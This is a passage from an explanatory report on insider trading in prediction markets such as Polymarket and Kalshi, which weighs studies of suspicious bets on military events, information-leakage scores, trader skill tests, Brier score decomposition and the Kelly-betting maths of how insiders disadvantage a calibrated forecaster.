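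Traders can also profit by trading well, without better information. Joshua Della Vedova finds that more accurate traders weren't more profitable, because they often bought after the price had adjusted (his paper is summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*). Patient traders who posted offers and took positions early did better. Trading skill probably explains few of the large bets placed minutes before an event, but it could explain many of the $680 bets.

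Luck plays a large part in who wins the most money. The Jerusalem Post reports that in a study of Polymarket accounts, only 12% of the biggest winners did better than random simulations of their own trading. The same research flagged 1,950 accounts as suspected insiders by other criteria. In *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, Nechepurenko (2026) points out that nobody knows how many of those flags are correct, and that Mitts and Ofir's screen doesn't explicitly separate skill from luck.

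The screen seems to find at least some real insiders. It flagged ricosuave666, whose most suspicious trade ranked 3,662nd, in the top 2% of flagged pairs. But thousands of trades ranked higher, and many of them probably came from people with no inside information.

### Longshot bets on military action

A simpler test is whether people who make large bets on unlikely events win more often than the prices imply. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) applied this test to every market that Polymarket settled from January 2021 to mid-March 2026. It found 66,425 longshot bets, which it defined as one wallet spending at least $2,500 on an outcome within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less.

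| Type of market | Longshot bets that won |
|---|---|
| All markets | 14% |
| All political markets | 25% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| What politicians will say | 23.6% |
| Military and defence | 51.8% |

This test has an important advantage over Mitts and Ofir's screen, because the researchers chose the bets by size and price and then counted both the winners and the losers. If prices are fair, bets at 35 cents or less win no more than 35% of the time on average, but the military bets won far more often.

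These figures also give a rough estimate of the share of bets that were informed. If informed bettors always won and everyone else won 35% of the time, the most that fair prices allow, informed bettors must have placed about 26% of the military longshot bets to bring the overall win rate to 51.8%. If the others won only as often as people who bet on elections did, the share rises to 37%. Either share would mean that informed trading was common among military longshot bets on Polymarket.

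Both estimates assume that prices accurately reflected public information, but they may not have. The collective acknowledges that longshots also win unusually often when most traders misjudge an event, as happened when Trump won in 2024. If traders underestimated how willing the United States and Israel were to use force in 2025 and early 2026, people without inside information would have made money by betting on strikes.

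The number of bets also overstates the amount of evidence, because all the bets on one strike win or lose together. Before the US attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, traders using eight wallets placed 19 longshot bets across three markets on whether a strike would happen by a certain day. All 19 won because of the same attack, and together the wallets made $1.8 million. Because so many bets depended on a few operations, the 51.8% could have been much lower if one or two had not gone ahead.

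The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's follow-up, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, found that high-volume traders and bots copied positions that suspicious wallets had taken first. One insider can therefore lead to many winning longshot bets, most of them by people who only saw the insider's trade on the blockchain. The 26% and 37% estimates would include these copied bets.

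### Late bets and winning wallets

The collective also found that winning military longshots outnumbered losing ones in most of the last 12 hours before markets closed. This pattern could arise without advance knowledge of the timing, because the researchers counted backward from when Polymarket settled each market. Many of these markets close early if the event happens, and when one does, every late bet on "Yes" wins, whatever the bettor knew. For example, someone who bought "Yes" every night until a strike would always have made a bet within a day of it. Some late buyers may also have bet after an attack began but before the price caught up. For the June 2025 attack, the researchers removed all trades made after the strike, which makes that case more convincing than the general pattern.

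A wallet that nearly always wins is another possible sign of insider trading. In markets where a small group such as an army or a central bank decides the outcome, 18% of wallets with longshot bets won at least 90% of them, compared with 11% in election and approval-rating markets, where the collective considers insider trading unlikely. A wallet can have a perfect record by winning its only longshot bet. If 11% is a fair baseline, about three fifths of the near-perfect wallets in the first group would be expected even without insiders.

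The August follow-up narrowed the search to wallets that bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their longshot bets. It found 152 such wallets in military markets, with winnings of more than $8 million. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, this profile fits most of the flagrant cases that journalists had already reported.

The profile has the same weakness as Mitts and Ofir's screen because it also selects wallets partly for having won. The wallets' average return of 132% therefore adds little to the evidence that their owners are insiders, although the collective presents it as further support. A return of that size follows almost entirely from the profile's definition, since anyone who wins 75% of equal bets at 35 cents makes 114%.

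The age of the accounts is better evidence because it wasn't used to select them. More than half of these wallets made their first longshot bet within two days of joining Polymarket, as one might expect if their owners joined to bet on inside information. But war headlines also attract new gamblers, which could explain the timing. The researchers tried to trace the money to real people, but it often passed through wallets that pooled many users' funds.

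The sums are small compared with total trading. Traders staked $9.3 million on winning military longshots, about 0.5% of the $1.9 billion bet in military markets. Mitts and Ofir's $143 million is about 0.3% of the $54.4 billion bet on all of Polymarket from January 2021 to mid-March 2026. Their estimate covers only two of those years, so it must be a larger share of the betting in those two years. Neither percentage measures how much insiders affect prices.

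### The bets before the Senate polls

A dispute in November 2026 showed how much the interpretation of a bet can depend on the rest of the trader's record. The New York Times reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had flagged a trader's large, profitable bets on the Senate races in Nebraska and Michigan. The trader had placed them on Polymarket and Kalshi before the release of polls that favoured the same candidates, including a Times/Siena poll of Michigan. This raised the possibility that someone had seen the poll results early.

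Two days later, Abrams (2026) published a fuller history of the trader's bets in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, an article for the crypto news site The Block. The trader had often made large, risky bets before, so these were less unusual than they had seemed. The trader made the Michigan bet while the Times/Siena interviews were still under way, so there was no final result to leak. As the Times itself had reported, the trader also held the positions until Election Day instead of selling when the polls came out.

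The last point matters because a leaked poll lets someone predict how the price will move when the poll is published, and the safest way to profit is to sell straight after the move. Holding until the election means risking that profit on how people vote. An insider who knows about a military raid knows the outcome itself, so they have good reason to hold until the contract pays the full dollar. This is why the Anti-Corruption Data Collective treats holding a winning position to the end as a warning sign. Whether holding counts for or against a trader therefore depends on what the inside information would have been.

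Abrams also matched blockchain deposits to Kalshi trades and concluded that the same person may have bet $153,000 on the Nebraska race about ten minutes after its poll came out. If so, at least that money followed public information. Two experts who reviewed the findings told The Block that the evidence didn't strongly suggest foul play. They didn't rule it out, since someone who had seen an early result could still have chosen to hold, and the match between the deposits and the Kalshi bets is an inference. Kalshi requires customers to show government ID, so it could check who placed the bets.

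## How much of what insiders know reaches the price before the news?

The amount varies widely. After a rumour spread at a university in early 2026, one Kalshi price moved more than halfway to the outcome before the event. In the same month, suspected insiders bet on an American attack on Iran, but an hour before the news the price still implied that an attack was unlikely. Evidence that insiders trade therefore doesn't show that the price reflects what they know. Nobody has a good estimate for markets in general, because the score designed to measure this works on very few of them.

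### The strike on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the hours before the attack, according to Mitts and Ofir, traders using six new wallets bought a Polymarket contract that would pay $1 if the US struck Iran by that date. They paid as little as 10 cents and made about $1.2 million in total. The owner of an account called Magamyman first traded 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price was 17 cents. According to Michigan Public (2026), that account made about $553,000 from bets on Iran and its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, whom an Israeli strike killed that day.

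*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives earlier prices for the same contract. The last column below shows the squared error from using each price as the forecast.

| Time | Price | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 | about 60 cents | 0.16 |
| February 21 | 20 cents | 0.64 |
| One day before the strike | 7 cents | 0.86 |
| 71 minutes before the news | 17 cents | 0.69 |

By the last day some people must have known that the attack was coming, and a price that fully reflected their knowledge would have been close to $1. The price rose from 7 to 17 cents, only about 11% of the way to $1. Some of that rise may have come from people watching public signs of military activity.

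The price had been a much better forecast four weeks earlier, when it can hardly have reflected the date of the attack. A forecaster with no inside information who stayed at 20% for the last week would have been more accurate than the price was an hour before the news. Traders may have had good reason to let the price fall, because a contract with a deadline should lose value as the deadline approaches and nothing happens. A similar contract for January 31 had reached 78 cents and then expired worthless.

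If the buyers using the six wallets paid 15 cents on average, they bought about 1.4 million contracts for roughly $210,000. Other people were willing to sell that many, presumably because bets on an attack within hours usually lose. As in Glosten and Milgrom's model, purchases move the price slowly when sellers think few buyers are informed.

The university rumour had a larger effect. In the week before the Super Bowl, Kalshi users traded 888,006 contracts on whether Jeff Bezos would attend. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that his stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event. Fraternity members bought No, and the price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30. The contract settled at No, so the price had already moved 57% of the way to zero. These insiders had good reason to hurry because each knew that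 others had heard the same thing. They also risked much less than someone who bets on a secret military operation.

### Whether an event happens, and when

Much of the inside information about Iran concerned the date of a strike. Polymarket lists the same question with several deadlines. On February 21, a contract on a strike by December 31 traded at 75 cents, and one on a strike by February 28 traded at 20 cents. Traders thus thought a strike that year was likely, but saw a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) that, if it happened, it would happen by February 28.

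Fan and colleagues use these two figures to split the profit on a contract bought at price p:

profit = G(Y − π) + Y(y − G)

Here π is the price of the contract with the latest deadline, and G is p/π. Y is 1 if the event happens by the latest deadline, and y is 1 if it happens by the contract's own deadline. A bet on the event happening at all earns the first term, and a bet on its date earns the second. Someone who bought the February 28 contract at 20 cents made 80 cents, about 7 from betting that a strike would happen at all and 73 from betting on the date.

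Fan and colleagues studied 282 sets of geopolitical contracts on Polymarket and estimate that only about one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. The margin of error for that part includes zero.

They also dated 208 unscheduled geopolitical events by the first report on the web, and looked up the most heavily traded contract that paid out because of each one. One day before the report, 56% of the contracts then trading cost 50 cents or more. The share was 64% six hours before and 78% one minute before. For military strikes, the median price a day ahead was 32 cents, compared with 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls. They found no sign that heavier trading brought earlier warnings.

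The sample contains only events that happened, and some of those would have had low prices even in a perfectly calibrated market, so these figures don't prove that the prices were badly calibrated. But a military strike takes planning, so somebody probably knows about it a day ahead, and a price of 32 cents leaves out most of what that person knows. The rise in the last few hours could reflect insiders' bets, or public reports that the researchers missed because their dates are accurate only to within hours.

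The pattern is very different for scheduled decisions. Prices were on the correct side of 50 cents a day ahead for all 51 central-bank decisions in the study, and a week ahead for 98% of them. Traders can predict most of these decisions from economic data and officials' speeches, so an accurate early price isn't a sign of a leak.

### The information leakage score

Nechepurenko proposed a measure of early price movement, the information leakage score, in *ForesightFlow* (2026):

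score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

A score of 0 means that the price got no closer to the outcome before the news, 1 means that it moved all the way there, and a negative score means that it moved away from it. The 57% figure for the Bezos contract comes from the same calculation, with 70 cents as the starting price.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026), Nechepurenko works through a contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by April 30. It opened at 25 cents on March 18. One minute before the time assigned to the event, a rescue operation on April 3, the price was 33.5 cents. The contract eventually paid $1, so the score is

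(0.335 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.113

About 11% of the total move therefore came before the event was public. The price had fallen over the last day and didn't change in the last two hours, so there is no sign of a late rush by insiders.

Traders then decided that the rescue probably didn't count as entering Iran. The average price dropped to 17 cents the next day and to a tenth of a cent by April 9, when the outside system that settles Polymarket's contracts ruled Yes. Someone who knew about the operation in advance could still have been unsure whether the contract would pay.

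The score depends heavily on which prices go into it. If Nechepurenko had used the price an hour before settlement instead of the price before the rescue, the score would have been −0.33. For the February 28 contract, the score is 0.11 if the calculation starts one day before the strike and about −1.1 if it starts on January 30.

Deadlines also distort the score, because the fair price falls as time passes without the event. Suppose a contract runs for ten days, and each day brings a 6.7% chance of the event until it happens. The fair opening price is 50 cents. If nothing has happened after eight days, the fair price is 13 cents. If the event then happens, the score is −0.74, even though the price was right throughout. Nechepurenko later corrected for this by comparing the price before the event with the price expected after that long without it. For recent military and corporate markets,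 the correction raised the median score from −0.55 to −0.34.

That later paper, *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), started with 12,708 Polymarket markets in categories where insider trading is plausible. Only 88 had the data that the score requires, and the result held up in only 12 of those when Nechepurenko slightly changed the assumed time of the event. Of 32 markets with documented suspicions of insider trading, only one qualified. That market, on the US approval of Bitcoin exchange-traded funds, scored 0.012. Many of the others depended on words with no precise meaning, such as "strike" or "custody", which makes it hard to say when the event happened.

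Twelve markets are far too few to estimate how much inside information Polymarket's prices contain. A larger sample would help only partly, because the score counts all early movement toward the outcome, including movement caused by analysts. A well-predicted interest-rate decision could get a high score without any leak.

### Who moves prices toward the outcome?

Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Jensen and Howard Kung (2026) mainly studied traders who win consistently, a larger group than the 1,950 Polymarket accounts they flagged as suspected insiders. Their data covered 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025.

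As Nechepurenko describes it, the researchers tested for skill by comparing an account's real profit with its profit in 10,000 random versions of its trading. Each version kept the market, size, price and timing of every trade but chose at random, event by event, whether the trader was buying or selling. The researchers ran the test on each account that had traded in at least ten events, and called a trader skilled if the real profit beat 95% of the random versions.

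By this test, 54,477 accounts (3.14%) were skilled. Another 29% had made money, but not enough to rule out luck. The skilled accounts' trades predicted both the next price movement and the final outcome. Gomez-Cram concludes that about 3% of accounts generate most of the price discovery (the movement of prices toward the outcome), and that the majority's losses fund these skilled accounts.

The number of accounts that passed the skill test is weak evidence by itself, because about one tested account in 20 would pass by luck. It is better evidence that many of the same accounts passed twice. The researchers divided the events at random into two groups, and 44% of the accounts that passed in the first group passed again in the second, compared with the 5% or so expected if the first result had been pure luck. In published studies of mutual-fund managers, the comparable figure is roughly 10%.

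It is less clear what these traders are good at. Someone could pass the test by routinely selling overpriced longshots, without knowing anything special about the events. Nechepurenko also points out that the test pools sports, politics and cryptocurrency, and that it can't distinguish private from public information.

Most of the skilled traders are probably not insiders like those in the Maduro and Iran cases. The 1,950 suspects are only about 0.1% of all accounts, and the researchers picked them by separate criteria, such as a new account, a focus on one event and no activity afterwards. The skill test excludes such accounts because it requires trades in ten events. TodayOnChain reports that the suspects' bets were too tied to particular events to drive the overall results. An insider with repeated access to secrets could still be among the 54,477 skilled traders.

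Gómez-Cram presents the finding as a challenge to the "wisdom of crowds", the idea that a market is accurate because it combines many people's knowledge. But 3% of a large market is still thousands of people, around 21,000 of Polymarket's 700,000 monthly users according to Futurism's *Crowd Control*. If these traders know different things and make different mistakes, the price still benefits from combining their views. The study shows that most participants add little, but the price's accuracy could still depend on a large and varied group. The study of a rule change in racing found instead that most of the information came from the majority of traders.

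The 3% result may not apply to wars either. Fan and colleagues ran a similar test on 71,133 accounts that had bet on geopolitical questions. For bets on whether events would happen, 5.0% of the accounts had a statistically significant profit, which is what luck alone would produce. For bets on timing, the researchers estimate that between 1.4% and 3.8% of the accounts they tested had skill.

### Traders who copy suspected insiders

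Polymarket's trades are public, so one insider's bet can influence many other traders. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective reported in August 2026 that high-volume traders and bots tended to follow likely insiders into markets on major military events. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* describes a suspected insider who bet on US action against Iran hours before the June 2025 strikes. A bot then bet $200,000, and a large trader bet $100,000.

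Copying insiders' bets could bring inside information into the price faster than insiders would by themselves. An insider might bet only $5,000 to avoid attention, but if other traders copied that bet with $300,000 of their own, the price would move much further. The collective is worried that foreign armies and intelligence agencies can watch the same bets.

However, the order of the bets doesn't prove that anyone copied them. The later traders may have reacted to the same public signs as the earlier ones. The researchers also identified likely insiders partly by how often they had won, which nobody could have known when someone placed the first bet from a new wallet. An hour before the news of the February 2026 strike, the price was still no higher than 17 cents, whatever copying had taken place.

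Copying is also a hard way to make money, because the copier buys after the price has moved. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia (2026) built a system that followed historically profitable Polymarket wallets, tested it with simulated and real trades, and found that the wallets' past performance was hard to turn into returns for a follower. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, high-volume traders lost 2% on average and bots lost 1%, although the two groups together took most of the total profit because they staked so much money.

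Fan and colleagues found that knowing which kinds of accounts were buying did not improve forecasts of events within the next three days. They added the previous day's net purchases to a forecast based on prices, looking separately at new accounts, very large accounts and accounts with a record of skillful timing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of events from non-events, the forecast scored 0.935 with prices alone and 0.923 with purchases added. But the researchers used one snapshot a day, so their test would usually miss someone who first bought an hour before the news.

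### Should prediction markets admit insiders?

The economist Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, has long argued that they should let insiders trade. If a market exists to produce accurate probabilities, excluding the people who know most defeats its purpose, because their trades push the price toward the truth. Companies often accept this reasoning for their internal markets. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* notes that firms commonly limit participation to insiders.

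The small price movement before the Iran strike doesn't refute Hanson's argument. People who fear prosecution have reason to bet late and keep their bets small. If the same bets were legal, they might come earlier and move the price further.

Critics reply that insiders drive away market makers, who supply liquidity through standing offers that let others trade without moving the price much. Market makers lose money to insiders, and in Glosten and Milgrom's model too many informed traders can shut a market down. Even if market makers only widen their spreads, analysts will find it harder to trade, and the price could end up less accurate than it would be without insiders.

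Hanson recognises part of this problem in his writing on stock markets. In *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, he observes that successful speculators make most of their profits from less skilled ones. If a market admitted only the best speculators, they would be competing for less money, which would probably make prices less accurate. Hanson's remedy is a subsidy, perhaps through an automated market maker. Whoever wants the forecast would pay for it by funding a program that would lose money on average to informed traders.

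So far, makers on Kalshi have not needed a subsidy to survive informed trading. Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million trades and compared contracts about a named person or company with contracts on economic data, market indices and asset prices. Trades moved prices further in the first group, and almost all of that movement was permanent, which suggests that informed traders were more active there. Yet makers earned more in the first group, 1.91 cents per contract compared with 0.82 in the second.

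Makers made this money from optimistic takers, who paid too much for Yes at every price level. As a result, makers who sold to them and held until settlement won 63.4% of the time. On contracts about named people and companies, makers gained 16.3 cents when they won and lost 23.1 cents when they lost. They won often enough to more than cover their losses, including those to informed traders.

This weakens the claim that any insider trading ruins a market, but it doesn't show what would happen if insiders could trade freely. Kalshi's rules forbid insider trading, and Bartlett and O'Hara's measure of informed trading includes trades by analysts. The makers' profit is also small, at 1.91 cents. If each additional insider trade cost them 50 cents, that profit would disappear once such trades reached about 4% of the total. Optimistic bettors might also leave if they came to believe they were usually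 trading against insiders.

The argument from accuracy also leaves out the harm a leak can do. Before the Iran strike, insiders' purchases can only have improved the public forecast slightly and for a few hours, but anyone in Tehran watching the blockchain could have taken them as a warning. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective wants an outright ban on the markets most vulnerable to insiders, including those on military events. Hanson's case is stronger for a company that wants to know in March whether a product will be ready in June. Its employees' bets could move the price while managers still have time to act, and the company could pay for the market itself.

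## Why does a calibrated forecaster lose to someone who knows more?

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while knowing very little. If someone else has all of that forecaster's information and more, and both use what they know perfectly, the better-informed forecaster's expected Brier score is lower by the mean squared difference between their forecasts. Betting can make the disadvantage worse, because the two will disagree most on questions where the better-informed forecaster knows something the other doesn't.

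### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split a Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

To calculate them, put all the forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Group k contains a share wₖ of the forecasts. Its stated probability is pₖ, and the event happened in a fraction oₖ of its cases. If ō is the frequency across all the questions, then

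uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

miscalibration = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)²

Statisticians usually call the middle term "reliability", although a lower value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) gives a two-step derivation. Within a group, the average squared error is the variance of the outcomes plus the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. The average variance within groups equals the total variance, ō(1 − ō), minus the resolution, which is the variance between groups. Bröcker (2008) extended the result to other proper scores and to questions with more than two answers in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*.

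Here are the parts for Anna and Ben, the rain forecasters from the start of this report. Clara picks the same ten rainy-looking days as Ben, but says 100% where he says 90%, and 0% where he says 10%.

| | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0.21 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Clara | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Clara is the only one who is miscalibrated, yet she does far better than Anna. Her miscalibration is also easy to correct from her record. Foster and Hart (2022) prove in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can do this as the forecasts come in, by replacing each number with the frequency of rain on earlier days that got the same number. In the long run, this removes the penalty for miscalibration and keeps the information in the forecasts, whatever the sequence of rainy and dry days.

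No such correction would help Anna, who needs a barometer. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra, who found a way to produce forecasts that are certain to become calibrated even if the forecaster knows nothing about the weather. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) states that a forecast is calibrated if and only if it is the best possible forecast from some set of information. A forecaster who knows only how often it rains can therefore be calibrated.

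### What missing information costs

Holzmann and Eulert (2014) proved in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that, under any proper scoring rule, extra information never worsens the expected score of a forecaster who uses it perfectly. For the Brier score, a short calculation gives the exact improvement.

Let y be the outcome (1 or 0), f the best forecast from public information, and g the best forecast by someone who has all of that information and more. Since y − f = (y − g) + (g − f),

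(y − f)² = (y − g)² + (g − f)² + 2(y − g)(g − f)

The last term averages zero. Once we fix everything the better-informed forecaster knows, both g and f are fixed numbers. The outcome then averages g, because g uses that knowledge perfectly, so y − g averages zero. Writing E for the average over all questions, we are left with

E(y − f)² − E(y − g)² = E(g − f)²

Suppose 1,000 events each have a 10% chance of happening, based on public information. A forecaster with only that information says 10% every time. Traders in the market learn in advance how 30% of the events will turn out, and the market price is 10% for the rest.

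| | Events | Number that happen | Public forecast | Market price | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market knows it will happen | 30 | 30 | 10% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Market knows it won't | 270 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 0.01 |
| Market doesn't know | 700 | 70 | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The public forecaster scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. The market scores 0 on the 300 events whose outcomes its traders know and 0.090 on the others, for an average of 0.063. The gap of 0.027 is the average of the last column, weighted by the number of events. Both are perfectly calibrated, but in Murphy's terms the market has a resolution of 0.027 and the public forecaster has a resolution of 0.

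Nine tenths of the gap comes from the 30 events that the public did not expect but the market had priced in. A test of 50 randomly chosen questions would include none of them about 22% of the time, and the public forecaster would then seem almost as good as the market.

The same result shows how much worse an old forecast scores than a newer one. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) treats forecasts made at different times as a special case, since the later forecaster knows everything the earlier one did. If football odds typically move by ten percentage points between Monday and kick-off, and both prices are ideal, Monday's price will score 0.01 worse.

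Real forecasters and markets don't use their information perfectly. If the public forecaster says h instead of the ideal f, and the market price is q instead of the ideal g, the same algebra gives

forecaster's score − market's score = E(g − f)² + E(h − f)² − E(q − g)²

The first term is the loss from missing information, the second is the forecaster's own error, and the third is the market's error. A well-reasoned forecast from public information can therefore beat a price set by better-informed traders, but only if those traders use what they know badly enough. In the example, the public forecaster would match the market only if the market's typical error reached 16 percentage points. The score difference alone isn't enough to calculate each of the three terms.

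The formula also assumes that the market has all the forecaster's information. An AI system that has read thousands of documents may have found something that no trader has noticed. Each side then has information the other lacks, so either could score better, and combining their forecasts could beat both.

### Adverse selection

Betting adds a further problem, because a trader bets only when their estimate differs from the market price. Suppose a calibrated model gives every event in a set of markets a 10% chance. In uninformed markets, the price is randomly 6 or 14 cents, equally often. In informed markets, insiders have moved the price to 50 cents if the event will happen and to 2 cents if it won't. A trader who follows the model and pays no spreads or fees buys below 10 cents and sells above it.

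The table shows 1,000 such markets, 200 of them informed. In the last column, the trader buys or sells one contract for each percentage point of disagreement.

| Price | Markets | Trade | Average profit per contract | Total, one contract per market | Total, stakes in proportion to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents (uninformed) | 400 | Buy | 4 cents | $16.00 | $64.00 |
| 14 cents (uninformed) | 400 | Sell | 4 cents | $16.00 | $64.00 |
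| 50 cents (informed) | 20 | Sell | −50 cents | −$10.00 | −$400.00 |
| 2 cents (informed) | 180 | Buy | −2 cents | −$3.60 | −$28.80 |
| All | 1,000 | | | $18.40 | −$300.80 |

To find the break-even points, let s be the share of markets that are informed. With one contract per market, the trader gains 4 cents on average in an uninformed market. In an informed one, the average loss is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8 cents. The trader breaks even when

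4(1 − s) = 6.8s, so s = 4/10.8 = 37%

A trader who stakes in proportion to disagreement with the market earns 4 contracts × 4 cents = 16 cents in an uninformed market and loses an average of 0.1 × (40 × 50) + 0.9 × (8 × 2) = 214.4 cents in an informed one. The trader therefore breaks even when 16/230.4, or 7%, of markets are informed. A trader who spent the same amount of money in every market would break even at 26%.

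Gu and colleagues proved that a forecaster with a better Brier score than the market's can profit by staking in proportion to its disagreement with the market. In this example, that guarantee no longer applies once more than 2.4% of markets are informed, because the model's score is then worse than the market's. The rule also puts the most money on the largest disagreements, which here are the cases where insiders know the model is wrong.

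The model is also not calibrated when we look at its sales and purchases separately. With 200 informed markets, the trader sells in 420 markets, where the event happens 14.3% of the time, and buys in 580, where it happens 6.9% of the time. Glosten and Milgrom's market maker quoted these same two figures as prices when one trader in five was informed. The trader faces the same risk as the market maker but acts as if both frequencies were 10%.

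In this artificial case, the trader could keep the whole $32 from the uninformed markets and lose nothing in the others by refusing any bet where the price is more than four points from the model's forecast. In real markets, the size of the gap doesn't separate informed from uninformed prices so neatly, and a large gap may also be the trader's best opportunity. Benter dealt with this by using past races to estimate how much weight the public's odds deserved.

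### How fast the money grows or shrinks

The Kelly formula, which Benter used to set his stakes, comes from a thought experiment about inside information. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler with a private wire that delivers results while bets are still available at the original odds. He proved that, at fair odds, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. If the wire is right 90% of the time and bets are at even odds, the gambler should stake 80% of the money each time, and it will grow by about 44% per bet.

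Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, give the version for a contract priced at q. A Kelly bettor who believes the chance is p ends up with p/q times the original money if the event happens, and (1 − p)/(1 − q) times if it doesn't. If the true chance is t, the average growth rate is

growth = t × ln(p/q) + (1 − t) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

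This is also the bettor's advantage over the price in the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A Kelly bettor's money therefore grows in the long run only if the bettor's forecasts score better than the prices.

If the trader with the 10% model sells at 50 cents and the event happens, the trader keeps only 0.10/0.50 of their money, a loss of 80% on one bet. The trader gains only about 1% on each uninformed market. The trader's money shrinks over time if more than 3.9% of markets are informed.

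Many gamblers stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same as moving their beliefs part of the way to the market price and staking the full Kelly amount. Staking half raises the break-even share in this example to 7.7%, but no fraction, however small, raises it above 12%. Smaller stakes reduce the damage from insiders but don't help the trader identify which markets to avoid.

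| Test of the 10% model | Share of informed markets at break-even |
|---|---|
| Better Brier score than the price | 2.4% |
| Growth with full Kelly stakes | 3.9% |
| Profit with stakes in proportion to disagreement | 7% |
| Growth with half Kelly stakes | 7.7% |
| Profit with the same sum in every market | 26% |
| Profit with one contract per market | 37% |

The losses also affect later prices. If everyone bets by the Kelly formula, the price is the average of their beliefs weighted by their money, so traders who do well gain influence over it. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the market's total logarithmic loss is at most ln(1/w) more than the best trader's, where w is that trader's initial share of the money. For a trader who starts with 1%, the limit is 4.6, no matter how many events follow. A skilled analyst who keeps betting can therefore make prices more accurate over time, but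 an insider who knows one secret has no time to gain influence this way.

### Why would anyone accept the other side?

In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed that inside information alone should produce no trade among fully rational people who start with the same beliefs and have no other reason to trade.

Suppose Alice thinks an event has a 10% chance, and Bob offers her 12 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. Her own information favors selling, but Bob makes the offer only when his information suggests that the contract is worth more than 12 cents, so Alice should estimate the chance given that Bob wants to buy. Bob should likewise take into account that Alice is willing to sell. Because one's gain is the other's loss, they can't both expect a profit averaged over all the cases in which they would trade. If they dislike risk, at least one will refuse.

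Beygelzimer and colleagues write that a rational bettor facing only rational opponents should bet nothing, since the price is at least as informative as anyone's own belief. They add that people trade anyway because they want to hedge, enjoy gambling, or are overconfident. An AI forecaster therefore needs opponents of this kind to make money in a market. Its operator ought to have some idea why the people on the other side are wrong, beyond the fact that the model's forecast differs from theirs.

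### Who could already know the answer?

The danger from insiders depends on the question. Nechepurenko looked for leaks in markets on military action, company announcements and regulators' decisions, and used markets on sports, weather and election polling, where leaks should be rare, as controls. More generally, a forecaster can sort questions by who could know the answer before the public does.

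| Question | Who could already know? | What limits a public forecaster? |
|---|---|---|
| A secret decision, such as a military strike by Friday | The people who made or are carrying out the decision | Mostly hidden facts, once the decision is made |
| An unpublished statistic, such as last month's inflation | Staff who have seen the figure | A hidden number that public data can help to estimate |
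| A match | Nobody, unless someone has fixed it | Mostly chance, with some hidden facts about injuries and line-ups |
| The weather next week | Nobody | Chance, and the limits of measurements and models |

An outsider's disadvantage depends as much on timing as on the subject. Six months before a strike, even the president may not have decided whether to order it, so an outsider is at little disadvantage, but a day before, dozens of people may know. Sports aren't a perfect control either, because insiders may know that a horse is lame.

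Until voting ends, an election is more like a match than a strike. Once the ballots are in, the result exists but the votes have not been counted, so forecasting it is more like forecasting an unpublished statistic.

We can now split a public forecaster's expected score by the source of the error. Let g be the ideal forecast from everything that anyone knows at the time, and let f and h be the ideal and actual public forecasts, as before. Then

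expected score = E[g(1 − g)] + E(g − f)² + E(h − f)²

The three terms are chance, hidden facts and the forecaster's own mistakes. Suppose one coin will be tossed tomorrow and another has already been tossed and covered. A forecaster would give heads a 50% chance for each coin and get a Brier score of 0.25 each time. All of the error for tomorrow's toss comes from chance. The error for the covered coin comes from a hidden fact, so better access to information could reduce only that error.

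"Irreducible" error therefore depends on what information the forecaster is allowed to use. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) defines the limit relative to a set of information, so a different set implies a different limit. Even the uncertainty attributed to "chance" in a weather forecast would shrink if meteorologists had more measurements.

### Can AI forecast geopolitics much better than people?

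In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that the inherent randomness of such events gives forecasts a high irreducible error, and that people are already close to this limit.

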